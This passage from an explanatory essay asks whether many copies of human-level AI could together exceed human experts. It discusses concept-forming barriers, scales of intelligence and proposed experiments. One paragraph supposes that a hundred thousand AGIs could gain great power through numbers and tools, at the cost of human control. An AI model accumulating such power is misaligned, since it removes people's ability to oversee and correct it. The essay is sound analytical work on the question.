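Getting from the knowledge of 1600 to general relativity is also an unfair test, because no person did that alone either. It took many people about three centuries and a great many observations. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that human concepts came from the work of whole societies over millennia. The thought experiment therefore shows that forming concepts is slow and depends on contact with the world, not that machines can't do it.

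#### What AI has discovered so far

Recent AI discoveries don't clearly settle the matter. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction among combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing way of thinking, and creating a new one. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised experts with a brilliant move in the board game Go, but people had supplied the rules. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI-generated proofs and AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures are also mostly combination or exploration.

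But the borders between Boden's categories are blurry. Even if Newton's comparison of the Moon with a stone created a new way of thinking, it did so partly by combining old ideas. An AI that kept combining more distant ideas might eventually produce something that everybody called a new concept, without crossing a clear border between the categories.

#### Would numbers help?

Genewein and colleagues think that a group might become an ASI even if the barrier kept every individual AI near the human level. Their standard for ASI is to outperform tens of thousands of experts, and most problems that experts work on don't require new basic concepts, so a group could meet the standard through speed, memory and good organisation. But they also write that "true ASI" would have to discover concepts from raw data, and a group might outperform the experts without doing that.

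More copies help with a problem only if each has some chance of solving it. Training on human text may have left each copy with a small chance of thinking of a new concept, or with no chance at all.

A group could also build instruments, run experiments and argue about the results, as human scientists did. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AIs may have to learn from raw sensor data and by interacting with the world. A group could run thousands of experiments at once, but each new concept would have to survive testing before the group could safely build on it, so the pace of experiments might limit its progress.

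This remedy fits the weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the problem is that models learn mostly from text. If Lerchner's philosophical argument is correct, giving computers sensors and running a hundred thousand of them would not be enough, because they would still lack experience.

Deutsch would probably say that a system stuck behind the barrier isn't an AGI, because by his definition an AGI can create new explanations. Genewein and colleagues only require an AGI to match the median person, and few people ever invent a fundamental concept. A hundred thousand of their AGIs might therefore include none that Deutsch would call an AGI.

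### Is there a single scale?

The chimpanzee argument places minds on a single scale, with chimpanzees below people and a superintelligence above people. Some sceptics reject this scale because, like Aguirre, they think intelligence has many dimensions. They conclude that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Vinding notes, for example, that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. A group of AGIs would probably also be stronger in some abilities than in others.

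Genewein and colleagues prefer a single continuum, based on Legg and Hutter's measure, which can score a group as well as a single mind. But they acknowledge that agents with similar scores may be good at very different things. Two systems with the same amount of intelligence by this measure could therefore still differ in kind. For example, a group of AGIs could outscore a brilliant individual AI by doing better at thousands of ordinary tasks, and still be unable to produce that AI's best idea.

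The question doesn't seem to need a single answer, because a group of AGIs could be far better than human organisations at engineering but no better at inventing fundamental theories. Whether someone calls the group superintelligent might depend on whether they want new drugs or a new physics.

Intelligence and power are different things, but the comparison between humans and chimpanzees tends to conflate them. The online post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says the comparison is compelling because humans control the future of life on Earth, including chimpanzees. But that control also depends on our numbers, tools and institutions. A hundred thousand AGIs could gain a great deal of power in the same way, even if they never had a thought that a person couldn't have. For anyone mainly worried about losing control of AI, it may not matter much whether the group is a new kind of intelligence.

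### What observations would help?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that comes close to separating these views. According to Genewein and colleagues, he asked in 2025 whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He thought the AI systems of the time clearly could not.

To learn about groups, researchers would have to run the test in several ways. They could give the problem to one copy for a long time, to many copies of the same model, and to a single more capable model, with about the same total computation in each case. They could also let some groups run experiments. The table shows what each view seems to predict.

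| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Minds differ in quality, as Yudkowsky thinks | A better model finds theories that no number of weaker copies find | Enough weaker copies match the better model on every kind of problem |
| Minds differ only in speed and memory, as Deutsch thinks | One true AGI can get there eventually, and people can come to understand the result | People never understand an AI's theory, even with good teaching, better tools and plenty of time |
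| Models trained on text face an abstraction barrier | Such models only recombine old concepts, however many copies run | A model trained only on text forms a new basic concept that leads to correct predictions |
| Intelligence is largely social | A group finds ideas that one copy doesn't, even with equal computation | A single copy does just as well |

The test would be difficult to run. There is much less text from before 1900 than developers use to train a large model, and later editions and notes could reveal the answer. The researchers would also know the answer and might hint at it in their questions. One success could be luck, so testing many discoveries would be better than relying on Einstein's. No failure could disprove Deutsch's view, since he could always say that people needed more time.

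Researchers could try a cheaper experiment with existing models. They could collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as formal proofs, and keep those that a new model solves easily but one copy of an older model doesn't. They could then give these problems to groups of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 copies of the older model, organised in several ways. If the larger groups solved more of the problems, numbers would be making up for quality. If some problems remained unsolved at every group size, that would be evidence of a threshold.

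Such a failure would be limited evidence, because a very small chance of success is hard to distinguish from none. If 100,000 independent attempts at a problem all fail, researchers can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3 in 100,000. Deutsch could also reply that today's models are on the chimpanzees' side of the line, so their failures are not evidence about AGIs. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, especially the first one widely accepted as AGI.
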